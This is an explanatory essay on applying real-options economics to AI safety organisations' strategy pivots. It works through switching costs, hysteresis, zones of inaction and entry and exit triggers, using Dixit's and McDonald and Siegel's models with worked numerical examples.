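# Switching costs, hysteresis and zones of inaction in AI safety strategy pivots

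## What a strategy pivot is and why it is costly to reverse

In AI safety, a strategy pivot is a change in an organisation's research agenda, staffing or public message that is costly to undo. Organisations consider pivoting when their expectations about AI change, especially about how soon very powerful systems will arrive. Opinion on that question shifts often. An organisation that responded to every shift would spend much of its time and money changing course, but one that never responded could end up with plans that are wrong by a decade about when those systems will arrive. Economists who study investment under uncertainty argue that when changing course is costly and the evidence keeps shifting, there is a range of evidence over which it is best to carry on as before. They call that range a zone of inaction, or a band for short.

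AI safety organisations try to reduce the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, whether because people misuse it or because it pursues goals nobody intended. Some do technical research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or studying their internal computations. Others advise governments, train newcomers or campaign. Many have fewer than twenty staff, so a change of plan affects nearly everyone.

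### Timelines and the choice of work

In AI safety, "timelines" means a probability distribution over when AI able to transform the world will arrive. The distribution can be very wide, though people talk of "short" and "long" timelines as if each were a date. In *Writing*, a collection of his shorter pieces, the philosopher Toby Ord recommends a wide distribution instead of either label. His own 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years, according to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*. Robert Wiblin's August 2026 write-up of an 80,000 Hours podcast episode with Ord gives Ord's median as 2038 for AI that could take over the world and would at least double scientific progress. Ord thinks arrival within nine months is less likely, but he does not rule it out.

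The date matters because some kinds of work take longer than others to produce results. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on where effort does most good, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If full automation is about three years away, a team can usefully write detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready now. Outreach to school students looks much better if it is twenty years away. A sixteen-year-old who hears about AI safety today would be thirty-six by then, but only nineteen in three years, with little time to contribute.

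The best response also depends on what an organisation has to offer. Forethought estimates that efforts to prevent an AI takeover have the most leverage (expected impact, given a particular arrival date) under timelines of two to ten years. Direct work by people who already know the field does best towards the short end of that range, and funding does best towards the long end because turning money into trained researchers and working projects takes time. The same news could therefore justify a pivot at a research group but not at a grant-maker. Forethought presents these estimates as rough.

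An organisation might hope to avoid the problem by choosing work that is useful no matter when AI arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives governments, companies and research funders roughly this advice. It recommends looking for actions that do reasonably well across several plausible futures, without first settling when artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with human-level ability across the board) will come. Wiblin reports that Ord gives governments similar advice, which is to hedge against an early arrival while also building the institutions and treaties that may take many years.

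Such hedging is easier for a government than for a team of twelve, which has to decide what its members will do this year. Doing the urgent work now and leaving the rest for later also has a drawback, because, as Forethought points out, some work for long timelines has to start early to be worth much. Hedging makes pivots rarer and smaller, but most small organisations still face them.

### Agenda, hiring and advocacy

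An agenda pivot changes which questions an organisation's researchers work on. A group might drop a mathematical theory that needs ten more years of work and start running safety tests on models already in use. The switch lowers output for months while people learn the new subject. It also leaves projects half-finished and leads to awkward conversations with the funders who paid for them. If the group later switches back, the old field has moved on, the software no longer runs, the collaborators have found other partners, and whoever understood the unfinished proof may have left.

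In a hiring pivot, an organisation changes who works there, or how many people do. A group that expects AI soon might close its two-year training fellowship and hire experienced engineers instead. The switch requires recruitment fees, severance pay and a lot of managers' time. To switch back, the group must rebuild the fellowship from nothing, when its former staff have settled in other jobs and applicants know it closed the programme once before.

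An advocacy pivot changes what an organisation tells the public and officials. For example, an organisation that has urged ministers to build up expertise over the coming decade might now want emergency legislation this year. To make the change, it has to draft new proposals, brief its allies and explain why last year's advice no longer holds. Going back damages its credibility. People who have been told that action is urgent, and then that it can wait, may give less weight to whatever the organisation says next. It can recruit an engineer with money but can't buy back that trust, so much of the harm from reversing a public message doesn't appear in any budget.

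Switching costs need not be equal in both directions, and people in the field disagree about which is larger. In an online exchange, *When Is AI Safety Research Harmful*, one contributor held that researchers unsure of the value of their work should carry on, because it is "much easier to stop a research program than to start one". Another replied that the opposite is often true, since a programme that pays people is hard to close, especially when only those people are expert enough to judge it. Both may be right, because closing a programme can cause serious internal conflict and restarting it can mean replacing a lot of lost skill. But the reply also gives some reason to suspect the first argument, since the people who judge a programme too valuable to interrupt may be the people it employs.

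### Sunk costs and switching costs

In an invented example, a research group has spent $2 million over two years on agenda A and is considering agenda B. The $2 million is a sunk cost, which the group cannot recover whatever it chooses, so it should not affect the decision. Moving to B would cost $300,000 in retraining and lost output. If later evidence favored A, returning to it would cost another $500,000, because the group would have to hire again and rebuild its software. These two sums should affect the decision because they are switching costs, the future costs of changing strategy in either direction.

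Suppose the group expects its work after a pivot, including any work on A after a return, to be worth $400,000 more than the work it would do by staying with A. After subtracting the $300,000 cost of moving, the pivot would bring a net gain of $100,000. But if there is a 30 per cent chance that the group will go back, the expected cost of the return is 0.3 × $500,000 = $150,000, which turns the gain into an expected net loss of $50,000.

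This calculation excludes the $2 million because counting money already spent would be the sunk-cost fallacy. If the group had spent $20 million and ended up with the same people and tools, the answer would be the same. The trained team and working software do matter, because they make further work on A more productive, and the group should count that future output at its full value.

A switching cost becomes a sunk cost once the organisation has paid it. If the group moves to B, it can no more recover the $300,000 than the original $2 million, and the relevant cost is now the $500,000 for going back. So two otherwise identical groups, one working on A and the other on B, each have a reason to stay where they are, even when they draw the same conclusions from the same forecasts.

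### Hysteresis, the band and whipsaw

Hysteresis is the failure of an effect to reverse when its cause is reversed. The nineteenth-century physicist James Alfred Ewing coined the word for iron and similar metals, in which temporary exposure to a magnetic field leaves a lasting effect, so the metal's present state depends on its past (Isaac 1992, *Hysteresis*). Economists use the word for the persistent influence of past economic events.

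Firms show the pattern when they open and close plants. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) observed that firms wait to invest until the price of their product is well above its long-run average cost, whereas standard theory predicts that they invest as soon as the price exceeds that cost. Once in business, they keep operating at a loss for long periods. A plant that opened because of a high price can therefore stay open long after the price has fallen back.

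Dixit's everyday example is a university dean who is slow to approve new posts when student numbers surge. The dean might be right to wait. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a department has 200 students and ten professors, and that the university's usual standard would justify an eleventh professor at 220 students. Because a permanent post can last thirty years and the surge may end sooner, the dean waits until enrolment reaches 250. When enrolment slips back to 215 some years later, the dean keeps the post, because removing a professor is expensive and the students may return. The dean would let the post lapse only if enrolment fell to 180.

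At 215 students, the department has ten professors if the surge never came and eleven if it came and went. Between 180 and 250 students, the range called the band, the number of professors stays the same. The band's upper edge is the entry trigger, the level of evidence at which to adopt a course, and its lower edge is the exit trigger, the level at which to drop it. Dixit's 1989 model derives both triggers for a firm. Outside the band the advice reverses, so a dean who still refused the post at 300 students would be making a mistake.

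Slowness alone does not prove that a dean has weighed any of this. Johnson and Turner (2009) studied how unevenly universities staff their departments and concluded that university politics may be a substantial part of the explanation. A department with few students and many professors, for example, may have allies on the budget committee. Switching costs and politics can produce the same inertia, and an observer who sees only the staffing figures cannot easily tell which is the cause.

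For an AI safety organisation, a forecast plays the role of enrolment. Suppose a group tracks the probability of transformative AI within five years and can run a programme designed for either an early or a late arrival. It adopts the early programme when the probability reaches 60 per cent and gives it up only when the probability falls below 30 per cent. At 45 per cent, a group whose estimate has fallen from 70 is still running the early programme, while a group whose estimate has risen from 20 is still running the late one. The two groups may differ only in where their estimates started, though an outsider might think they disagree about AI.

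Without a band, the group would have a single threshold, say 45 per cent, and would change programme whenever its estimate crossed it. If the estimate went from 43 to 48 and back to 44 within a year, the group would pivot twice. This is called a whipsaw. The group would incur the switching cost both times, closing a fellowship and then reopening it, and end the year with the programme it began with. With a band, the group would ignore such small movements. However, it would also respond more slowly to movements that last, and if the band were too wide, it could miss a change that mattered.

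### An idea from the economics of investment

The theory behind the band was developed largely in the 1980s. *Investment and Hysteresis* cites Ben Bernanke's 1983 paper on irreversible investment and business cycles, two papers by Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel in 1985 and 1986 on the option to shut down and the value of waiting, and work by Robert Pindyck in 1988 and Dixit himself in 1989. It also cites Robert Merton's 1973 paper on the pricing of financial options. A financial option gives its holder the right, without the obligation, to buy or sell something at a set price, and the holder gains by not using it too early. Dixit explains that waiting is similarly valuable to a firm with a possible investment, because the firm learns more about the project's prospects over time. He concludes more generally that "a great deal of inertia is optimal" when people make a series of decisions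 in an uncertain environment.

Economists built this theory for a field well outside AI safety organisations. No published model appears to use costs and probabilities drawn from such organisations. The closest work concerns AI companies or their regulators.

*Real Option AI* (2025) is close in structure. It models a firm that can make a cheap, reversible patch to its product or a costly pivot, while the underlying state of its technology, which only the firm can see, drifts and fluctuates. The model accounts for long quiet spells, frequent small patches and rare pivots, roughly the pattern we would expect from an organisation with a band of inaction. But the pivot is a change to a commercial product, and the firm also controls how often the public receives noisy signals of the product's performance and safety.

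*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies option theory to the race between developers of AGI. A developer's system may prove enormously valuable or ruinous, which ought to make waiting and testing attractive, but waiting is much less attractive when a rival may deploy first. The model is about when to release a dangerous technology, and a safety organisation choosing between two research programmes faces a different prize and different rivals.

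*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who decides how an AI company divides its computing power between research on stronger models, safety research and customers, starting from shares of 50, 5 and 45 per cent. Among the simple rules tested, committing to constant shares before anyone knows how well safety research works loses little, unless the safety work also makes the models more capable. This is some evidence that a fixed plan can be nearly as good as a better-informed one. But the paper is about who should give up compute for safety and when, not what a small nonprofit loses by changing its strategy.

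A precise estimate of a safety organisation's zone of inaction deserves less trust than one for a firm in Dixit's account. The firm can look up the market price of its product and check its accounts to see whether it is losing money. A safety organisation works from forecasts that disagree with one another, and nobody can directly observe the benefit it seeks, which is a lower chance of catastrophe. Part of what it could lose by pivoting is other people's trust. Anyone estimating the width of its zone therefore has to supply most of the numbers by judgement.

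## Why waiting can beat a pivot that already looks worthwhile

An organisation can reverse most pivots if it bears a further switching cost. But the reason to delay a pivot is easiest to see when the pivot is irreversible and the organisation can only choose whether to make it now, later or never.

### A pivot that costs 100

Suppose a safety group could rebuild itself around work that is useful mainly if powerful AI arrives soon. The pivot costs 100, in whatever unit the group uses to measure the good it does, and the group can never reverse it. The new work is worth 220 if timelines turn out to be short and 20 if they turn out to be long. (These numbers are invented.) If p is the probability of short timelines, the expected gain from pivoting today is

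220p + 20(1 − p) − 100 = 200p − 80.

This is positive when p is above 40 per cent. At 50 per cent the group can expect to gain 20, so on an ordinary cost-benefit calculation it should go ahead.

Suppose the group can also wait a year, after which it will know whether timelines are short or long. Waiting loses 20 per cent of the payoff, because the work has less time to have an effect. A delayed pivot is therefore worth 176 if timelines are short and 16 if they are long, and it still costs 100. If the group learns that timelines are short, it pivots and gains 76. If it learns that they are long, it keeps its old programme and neither gains nor loses. The expected gain from waiting is 76p, which at 50 per cent comes to 38, nearly twice the gain from pivoting today.

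Pivoting now is better only if 200p − 80 is greater than 76p, which requires p to be above 64.5 per cent.

| Probability of short timelines | Expected gain from pivoting now | Expected gain from waiting a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −20 | 22.8 | Wait |
| 40% | 0 | 30.4 | Wait |
| 50% | 20 | 38 | Wait |
| 60% | 40 | 45.6 | Wait |
| 70% | 60 | 53.2 | Pivot now |
| 80% | 80 | 60.8 | Pivot now |

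Between 40 and 64.5 per cent, the pivot has a positive expected value, but the group should still wait. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, explain why a positive expected value is not enough. An investor can't make the same investment both today and tomorrow, so they have to compare investing today with investing tomorrow, as well as with doing nothing. The paper's opening example is a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can reverse a decision to postpone the canal, but it can't restore the park once it has built the canal. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

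The gap between an investment that looks worthwhile and one that is worth making now can be very wide. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a factory that costs 800 to build and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 100 this year, and from next year the price will be either 150 or 50 permanently. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, building now has a positive expected value if the chance of the higher price is above 20 per cent, yet the firm should wait unless that chance is at least 88 per cent. If the price rises, waiting costs the firm only about 27, because it misses 100 in sales but saves about 73 by paying for the factory a year later. If the price falls, waiting saves it from a loss of 200.

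### The bad news principle

The same reasoning applies to the safety group's choice. If timelines are short, waiting a year loses the group 44, the difference between 220 and 176. If they are long, waiting avoids a loss of 80, since the group would have spent 100 on work worth 20. It should pivot now only if 44p is greater than 80(1 − p), which again means p must be above 64.5 per cent.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), an early version of his 1983 paper, Bernanke gives the general rule that an investor should commit only when the cost of delay exceeds the chance that new information will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. The rule doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, and Bernanke points out that it holds even for investors who enjoy gambling. The safety group above doesn't dislike risk either, since it picks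 the option with the higher average.

For a given cost of delay, only the bad outcomes affect whether to wait. Economists call this the bad news principle. "Bad" means bad for the investment, so for the safety group the bad news would be that timelines are long, which most people in AI safety would be glad to hear. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why the size of the good news doesn't affect the decision. Once good news arrives, an investor who waited for it and then invests earns the same profits from that point on as one who invested at the start, so their results differ only in the period before it.

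If the pivot were worth 1,000 instead of 220 under short timelines, but a year's delay still lost the group 44, the threshold would stay at 64.5 per cent. If a mistaken pivot lost the group 160 instead of 80, the threshold would rise to 78.4 per cent. If the new work were worth 110 even under long timelines, no news could make the group regret the pivot, so it would have no reason to wait.

However, a larger prize often increases the loss from delay too. If a year's delay still lost 20 per cent of the payoff, and the payoff were 1,000, the loss would be 200 and the group should pivot at anything above 28.6 per cent. Someone who argues for acting now because the stakes are enormous may therefore be right, but they have to show that the delay itself would lose a lot.

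### When the news arrives gradually

In the example, the group learns everything on one day, but evidence about AI usually comes in pieces. McDonald and Siegel (1986) solved a version of the problem in which evidence never stops coming, and their version became a standard model of irreversible investment.

Let V be the value of the pivot's benefits if the group makes the pivot today, and let I be its cost. The group always knows the current V, but V keeps moving at random. Over a short time dt, it changes by

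dV = μV dt + σV dz,

where dz is a random shock that averages zero. The remaining symbols are:

- μ, the drift, is the average rate at which V grows in a year.
- σ, the volatility, is roughly how much V typically moves in a year, as a fraction of its value.
- r, the discount rate, is the yearly rate at which the group marks down benefits that come later.

The group has to choose a trigger V\*, the value at which it will pivot. A higher trigger brings a larger gain, V\* − I, but the group will probably wait longer for it, and V may never get there. McDonald and Siegel show that one unit of benefit, received when V first reaches V\*, is worth (V/V\*)^β today. The group should therefore choose the trigger that makes (V\* − I) × (V/V\*)^β as large as possible, and the answer is

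V\* = β/(β − 1) × I,

with

β = ½ − μ/σ² + √[(μ/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²].

The number β measures how heavily the group should discount a gain it can get only after V rises. When β is large, waiting for a higher V loses much of the gain's value, so the trigger is close to the cost. The formula works only if r is greater than μ. Otherwise, as Pindyck notes, the investor would always do better to keep waiting.

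With a discount rate of 4 per cent, no drift and a volatility of 20 per cent, σ² is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and 2r/σ² is 0.08/0.04 = 2. The square root is √(¼ + 2) = 1.5, so β is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. β/(β − 1) is then also 2, so the group should not pivot until the benefits are worth twice the cost.

Trying other triggers confirms this. Suppose the pivot costs 100 and V is currently 100, so pivoting today would gain nothing. With a trigger of 150, the plan is worth 50 × (100/150)², or about 22. A trigger of 200 gives 100 × (100/200)² = 25, and a trigger of 300 gives about 22. So a pivot with no net value today is worth 25 as long as the group keeps the choice open.

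McDonald and Siegel describe the factor of two as a rule of thumb for cases with no drift and σ² equal to the discount rate. The factor changes a good deal with other inputs, as these results from the formula show.

| Discount rate | Drift | Volatility | β | Trigger for a pivot that costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 10% | 3.37 | 142 |
| 4% | 0 | 20% | 2.00 | 200 |
| 4% | 0 | 30% | 1.57 | 276 |
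| 8% | 0 | 20% | 2.56 | 164 |
| 4% | −5% | 20% | 4.00 | 133 |

Higher volatility raises the trigger. McDonald and Siegel attribute this to the large gains a patient investor might catch. But under the bad news principle, the reason seems to be that higher volatility also makes large falls more likely, and waiting is worthwhile because it helps the investor avoid them. Maoz supports this reading with a model in which profits move up and down in steps. In that model, a regulation that cuts profits only at levels above the entry trigger makes the investment worth less but doesn't move the trigger.

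A safety group should not adopt the factor of two unchanged. V can rise without limit in McDonald and Siegel's model, but in the earlier example the benefits can never be worth more than 220, because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. The formula also requires constant volatility. Even so, a sensible margin can be as large as the whole cost of the pivot with quite ordinary inputs.

### Real option value and quasi-option value

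Environmental economists had arrived at a similar idea in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied choices such as whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore. The value they identified is called quasi-option value. It is so similar to the option value in the investment models, usually called real option value, that even specialists have confused the two.

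*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) sets out the earlier model in two periods. A planner can develop the land in the first period, which leaves no later decision to make, or leave it alone and decide in the second. The paper then compares two planners who both leave the land alone at first. One expects to learn the true benefits before the second period and will decide then, while the other expects to learn nothing and plans on today's averages. Quasi-option value is the difference between their expected gains, which is the value of the information to someone who has already decided to wait.

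Whether to wait depends on real option value, which is the gain from being able to wait, compared with the better of acting now and never acting. This gain already accounts for losses from delay.

The quasi-option value and the real option value differ in the safety group's example. At a 50 per cent probability of short timelines, waiting and learning is worth 38. If the group waited without learning, the delayed pivot would have an expected payoff of 96 and a cost of 100, so the group would drop it and gain zero. The quasi-option value is therefore 38. The real option value is only 18, because the group could have gained 20 by pivoting at once.

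At 80 per cent, treating the quasi-option value as a reason to wait would lead to the wrong decision. Waiting and learning is worth 60.8 and waiting without learning is worth 44, so the quasi-option value is 16.8. But pivoting at once is worth 80, so the group should not wait, and the real option value is zero.

Fisher argued that quasi-option value and real option value were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. They split real option value into quasi-option value and the effect of postponing when nobody learns anything. In the example at 50 per cent, quasi-option value is 38 and the effect of postponing is −20, so real option value is 18. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) concludes that quasi-option value has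 only limited use in applied work. For an organisation deciding when to pivot, real option value is the one to calculate.

### Four conditions

Waiting can beat a pivot that already looks worthwhile under four conditions. *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects* (Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, 2003) traces this whole literature to the first three: investors face uncertainty, cannot fully recover what they spend, and have some freedom over timing. The OECD's account of quasi-option value also requires an opportunity to learn.

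- The pivot is irreversible, at least in part. If the group could get its 100 back on finding that timelines were long, it would have little to fear from starting now. A pivot that it can reverse at a cost falls in between.
- The uncertainty continues. A group that already knows which world it is in has nothing to wait for.
- Information arrives while the group waits. Bernanke notes that uncertainty which is unlikely to shrink soon gives no reason to delay.
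- The opportunity survives the wait. If the group can pivot this year or never, its threshold goes back to 40 per cent.

The value of waiting depends on how much the group learns, and the example assumes that a year settles when powerful AI will arrive, which it rarely does. Suppose instead that the year brings a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether timelines are short or long. The group then makes its final choice, pivoting if the signal points to short timelines and staying put otherwise. The expected gain from waiting falls from 76p to 77.6p − 16.8, because the group will sometimes pivot by mistake and sometimes miss a pivot it should have made. Acting now is then better if the probability of short timelines is above 51.6 per cent, rather than 64.5 per cent. The range in which waiting beats a pivot that already looks worthwhile still starts at 40 per cent, but it is less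 than half as wide.

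## Two thresholds, one for switching and one for switching back

A group that can never undo a pivot needs only one threshold, the level of evidence at which it should pivot. If the group can go back at a cost, it needs a second threshold for returning, and the two depend on each other. A pivot is less risky when it can be reversed, so the group can make it on weaker evidence. Going back is also less risky if the group can pivot again later. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) worked out both thresholds together for a firm deciding when to enter and leave a market.

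### The band without uncertainty

A band exists even if the future is known. Suppose a firm can make one unit of a product each year at a running cost of 1. It must pay 4 to enter the market, can leave for free, and has a discount rate of 2.5 per cent. If the price P never changes, entering gains the firm P − 1 every year for ever, which is worth (P − 1)/0.025, or 40(P − 1), today. This exceeds the entry cost of 4 when P is above 1.1. Economists call 1.1 the full cost because it is the running cost of 1 plus a year's interest of 0.1 on the entry cost.

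Once the firm is in the market, the 4 it spent to enter is a sunk cost, and it should stay as long as the price covers the running cost. It should therefore enter above 1.1 and leave below 1. Between those prices it should keep doing what it is already doing, whether producing or staying out. If leaving also had a cost, the firm would accept a small yearly loss to avoid paying it, and the lower threshold would fall below 1.

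*Modelling economic hysteresis losses caused by sunk adjustment costs* (Göcke and Matulaityte, 2015) calls a firm of this kind a "non-ideal relay", a term from the mathematics of hysteresis for a switch that turns on at one level and off at a lower one. In the paper's simplest model, the firm looks only one period ahead, so the two thresholds differ by the sum of the entry and exit costs. With the numbers above, such a firm would enter only at a price above 5, because one year's sales would have to repay everything. A longer horizon spreads the cost over more years and narrows the gap between the thresholds. Whatever the horizon, a firm that enters and later leaves loses both its entry and exit costs, the commercial equivalent of a whipsaw.

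### From a firm to a safety organisation

A safety organisation is already running a programme before it pivots, so the loss to count against the new programme is the old work it gives up.

| Quantity in the model | For a firm | For a safety organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Idle state | Out of the market | Running the old programme |
| Active state | In the market | Running the new programme |
| Price, P | Yearly income from one unit of output | Value of a year's work on the new programme |
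| Running cost, w | Yearly cost of producing that unit | Value of a year's work on the old programme |
| Entry cost, k | Building a plant | Retraining, recruitment and lost output during the pivot |
| Exit cost, l | Severance pay and clean-up | Closing the new programme and restoring the old one |
| Discount rate, r | Return the firm could earn elsewhere | Rate at which the group marks down later benefits |
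| Volatility, σ | Typical yearly movement in the price | Typical yearly change in the value of the new work as evidence arrives |

The model keeps w constant, which suits an old programme that is about equally useful whenever powerful AI arrives. If w is 1, the other quantities are measured in years of the old programme's output. An entry cost of 4 then means that pivoting loses the equivalent of four years of that output, which is a lot for a change of research agenda, while an entry cost of 0.4 means losing about five months.

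### Two states that are options on each other

Dixit assumes that the price follows the same kind of random process as V in McDonald and Siegel's model:

dP = μP dt + σP dz.

Like V, the price has no upper limit, so the model needs changes before it can describe a group that tracks a probability.

An idle firm earns nothing but still has value, because it can pay k to become active. An active firm can likewise pay l to become idle. Dixit therefore treats each state as a call option (an option to buy) on the other. A firm that enters gets the income from production and the right to leave, and a firm that leaves regains the right to enter.

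Let V₀ be the value of the idle firm and V₁ the value of the active firm. Both depend on the current price. Since the idle firm has no income, its owner's whole return must come from growth in V₀, and that growth must average r a year. In symbols,

½σ²P²V₀″ + μPV₀′ = rV₀.

The left side is the expected yearly growth in V₀. V₀′ is the slope of V₀, or how fast it rises with the price, and V₀″ is its curvature. The curvature matters because, when V₀ curves upwards, a rise in the price adds more to it than an equal fall takes away, so random price movements raise V₀ on average even if the price has no drift.

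The active firm also earns P − w a year, so its equation has one more part:

½σ²P²V₁″ + μPV₁′ + P − w = rV₁.

The solutions are

V₀ = BP^β

and

V₁ = P/(r − μ) − w/r + AP^(−α).

Here β is the same number as in McDonald and Siegel's formula, and α equals β − 1 + 2μ/σ². In V₁, the first two terms are the value of staying in the market for ever, and AP^(−α) is the value of being able to leave. That option loses value as the price rises, because the firm becomes less likely to use it. BP^β is the value of being able to enter, which grows with the price. A and B are still unknown, because the value of an option depends on when the firm will use it.

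### Why the conditions fix two triggers

Let H be the entry trigger and L the exit trigger. At each one, the firm must be indifferent between switching and staying put, which gives two conditions known as value matching:

V₁(H) − k = V₀(H)

V₀(L) − l = V₁(L).

These conditions hold for any pair of triggers the firm might choose, good or bad, so they can't identify the best pair. For that, the two values must also have the same slope at each trigger, a requirement called smooth pasting:

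V₁′(H) = V₀′(H)

V₁′(L) = V₀′(L).

To see why, suppose the active firm's value rose more steeply with the price at H than the idle firm's value did. The idle firm could then do better by waiting briefly. If the price rose, it would enter and get the larger gain, and if the price fell, it would stay out and avoid the larger loss. For a short enough delay, this advantage exceeds the income the firm misses by waiting. If the active firm's value rose less steeply, entering would already have been worthwhile at a slightly lower price. In both cases H would be the wrong trigger, and a similar argument applies at L.

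We now have four equations in four unknowns, A, B, H and L. No simple formula gives the solution, but a computer can find it quickly. Shirakawa, in *Evaluation of Investment Opportunity under Entry and Exit Decisions*, proved that when the price follows this process, no more complicated plan does better than a pair of fixed triggers.

### The central case

Dixit's central case uses the costs and discount rate from the example without uncertainty, and adds a volatility of 10 per cent with no drift. Uncertainty raises the entry trigger from 1.1 to 1.4667 and lowers the exit trigger from 1 to 0.7657, which makes the band between them seven times as wide. The firm should not enter until the price is a third above full cost, and once in, it should keep producing until the price is 23 per cent below running cost.

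With these inputs, β is 2.79 and α is 1.79, and solving the equations gives A ≈ 7.68 and B ≈ 6.36. At the entry trigger, staying in the market forever is worth 40 × 1.4667 − 40, or 18.67, and the option to leave is worth 3.87. The active firm is therefore worth 22.54, or 18.54 after subtracting the entry cost of 4, which equals the idle firm's value at that price. At the exit trigger, staying forever would mean a loss of 9.37, but the option to leave is worth 12.39, so the active firm is worth 3.02, the same as the idle one.

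Inside the band, the best choice depends on whether the firm is already active. At a price of 1.2, an idle firm would gain 9.54 by entering, after paying the entry cost, but it is worth 10.59 if it waits. At a price of 0.9, an active firm loses 0.1 a year, but it is worth 5.28 if it stays and 4.74 if it leaves. It stays because the price may recover and re-entering would cost another 4.

The firm acts sooner when it can reverse its decision. If it could never leave, it should not enter until the price reached 1.71. If it could leave but never return, it should stay until the price fell to 0.64. Similarly, a safety organisation can justify pivoting earlier if it is easier to return to the old programme. Keeping that programme's code in working order, for instance, can be a reason to try the new one sooner.

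A wide band also means fewer switches back and forth. Göcke and Matulaityte find that strong fluctuations cause disproportionately large losses across a market, because a big swing pushes many firms through both thresholds. They also find that taking uncertainty into account reduces these losses, because firms that wait don't respond to small price changes.

### Small costs and low volatility

Dixit found that a sizeable band remains even when switching is cheap. With an entry cost of 0.4 instead of 4, the entry trigger is still 15 per cent above the full cost of 1.01, and the exit trigger is 13 per cent below running cost. This 90 per cent cut in the entry cost narrows the band by only about 58 per cent.

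A firm gains very little by switching as soon as the price passes the break-even point. At a price of 1.02, a firm that enters earns 0.02 a year more than its running cost, and an ordinary price movement could wipe that out within weeks. So small a gain doesn't justify even a small entry cost. *Re-Interpreting the Failure of Foreign Exchange Market Efficiency Tests* (1990) applies the same reasoning to currency speculators, for whom small transaction costs and uncertainty are enough to produce a large band of inaction.

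Low volatility doesn't remove the band either. At a volatility of 2.5 per cent, a quarter of the central figure, the equations give an entry trigger 10 per cent above full cost and an exit trigger 9 per cent below running cost. The table gives the solutions for these and two other cases, all with a running cost of 1 and a discount rate of 2.5 per cent.

| Entry cost | Exit cost | Volatility | Band without uncertainty | Exit trigger | Entry trigger |
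|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 10% | 1.00 to 1.10 | 0.766 | 1.467 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 10% | 1.00 to 1.01 | 0.871 | 1.166 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.5% | 1.00 to 1.10 | 0.909 | 1.212 |
| 4 | 0 | 20% | 1.00 to 1.10 | 0.655 | 1.783 |
| 4 | 4 | 10% | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.653 | 1.556 |

The last row adds an exit cost of 4. The firm stays longer once it has entered, but it is also slower to enter because it may later have to pay to leave. A safety organisation whose public warnings would be hard to withdraw should therefore require stronger evidence both before issuing them and before withdrawing them.

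The row with an entry cost of 0.4 is probably closest to an agenda pivot that loses five months of work. A group in that position should pivot when it judges a year of the new work to be worth about 17 per cent more than a year of the old, and go back when it judges the new work to be worth about 13 per cent less. Few groups can estimate the value of their research that precisely, so a group could easily mistake an error in its estimate for a real move from one trigger to the other.

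### Rusting

In Dixit's model, a firm that stops producing loses its capacity at once and has to pay the whole entry cost again if it returns. This loss of unused capacity is called rusting. It happens to a ship laid up without maintenance, and to a research team whose members take other jobs and forget how the experiments worked.

A firm keeps producing at a loss because idle capacity rusts. If idle capacity lasted forever and needed no upkeep, the firm in the central case could stop whenever the price fell below 1 and restart at no cost when the price recovered, so it would never produce at a loss. The first entry would still cost 4, and solving the model for that case gives an entry trigger of about 1.41, not much lower than the 1.4667 with rusting. Rusting therefore makes firms slow to leave a market but contributes much less to their delay in entering it.

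Most capacity rusts only partly. If nine-tenths of it survived a closure, coming back would cost 0.4. A firm already in the market would then leave at 0.871 and return at 1.166, as in the table's second row. A safety group could make an old programme rust more slowly by documenting its methods or by keeping two of its eight researchers on the subject, although it would have to keep paying their salaries.

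That cost can make a pause a poor choice. Bertolosi, Fusai and Kyriakou (2025), in *Alternative Price Dynamics and Valuation of Flexible Strategies*, model a firm that can suspend production or abandon it permanently. Suspending production costs the firm a fixed 0.1 a year, whereas abandoning it returns half of the initial investment of 20. In the most volatile of three scenarios, the firm suspends production at a price of 1.36, resumes at 2.16 and abandons it at 0.93. In the two less volatile scenarios, it never suspends production because the price reaches the abandonment level first. A safety group gets no such payment for closing a programme, so it has more reason to keep a small team in place. But the team is worth paying for only if there is a fair chance the group will need the old programme again.

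Research may also be an exception to the rule that a firm keeps operating after it starts losing money. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, studies a firm that pays for a research project without knowing what it will produce. The firm is slow to start, as in Dixit's model, but it may abandon the project quickly as the prospects worsen, sometimes while the expected profit is still positive. So a safety organisation can't assume that an optimal exit trigger always lies below the point where its work stops looking worthwhile.

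### When evidence lasts and when it fades

All the figures in the table assume that the price moves randomly, with no tendency to return to earlier levels. Baldwin (1989), in *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, examined a much broader class of processes and confirmed that the band tends to widen as sunk costs grow. But the effect of volatility depends on which process the price follows.

A group that knew only the volatility of two forecasts would treat them alike if both typically moved by ten points a year, even if one's changes lasted and the other soon returned to its old level. If the yearly movement doubled to twenty points, the first forecast could end up much further from where it started after a decade, while the second would mostly produce larger false alarms.

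Baldwin also found that when shocks last longer, well-established firms become more likely to leave, and the band narrows for firms that are only marginally profitable. A firm has less reason to wait out a bad shock that will probably persist.

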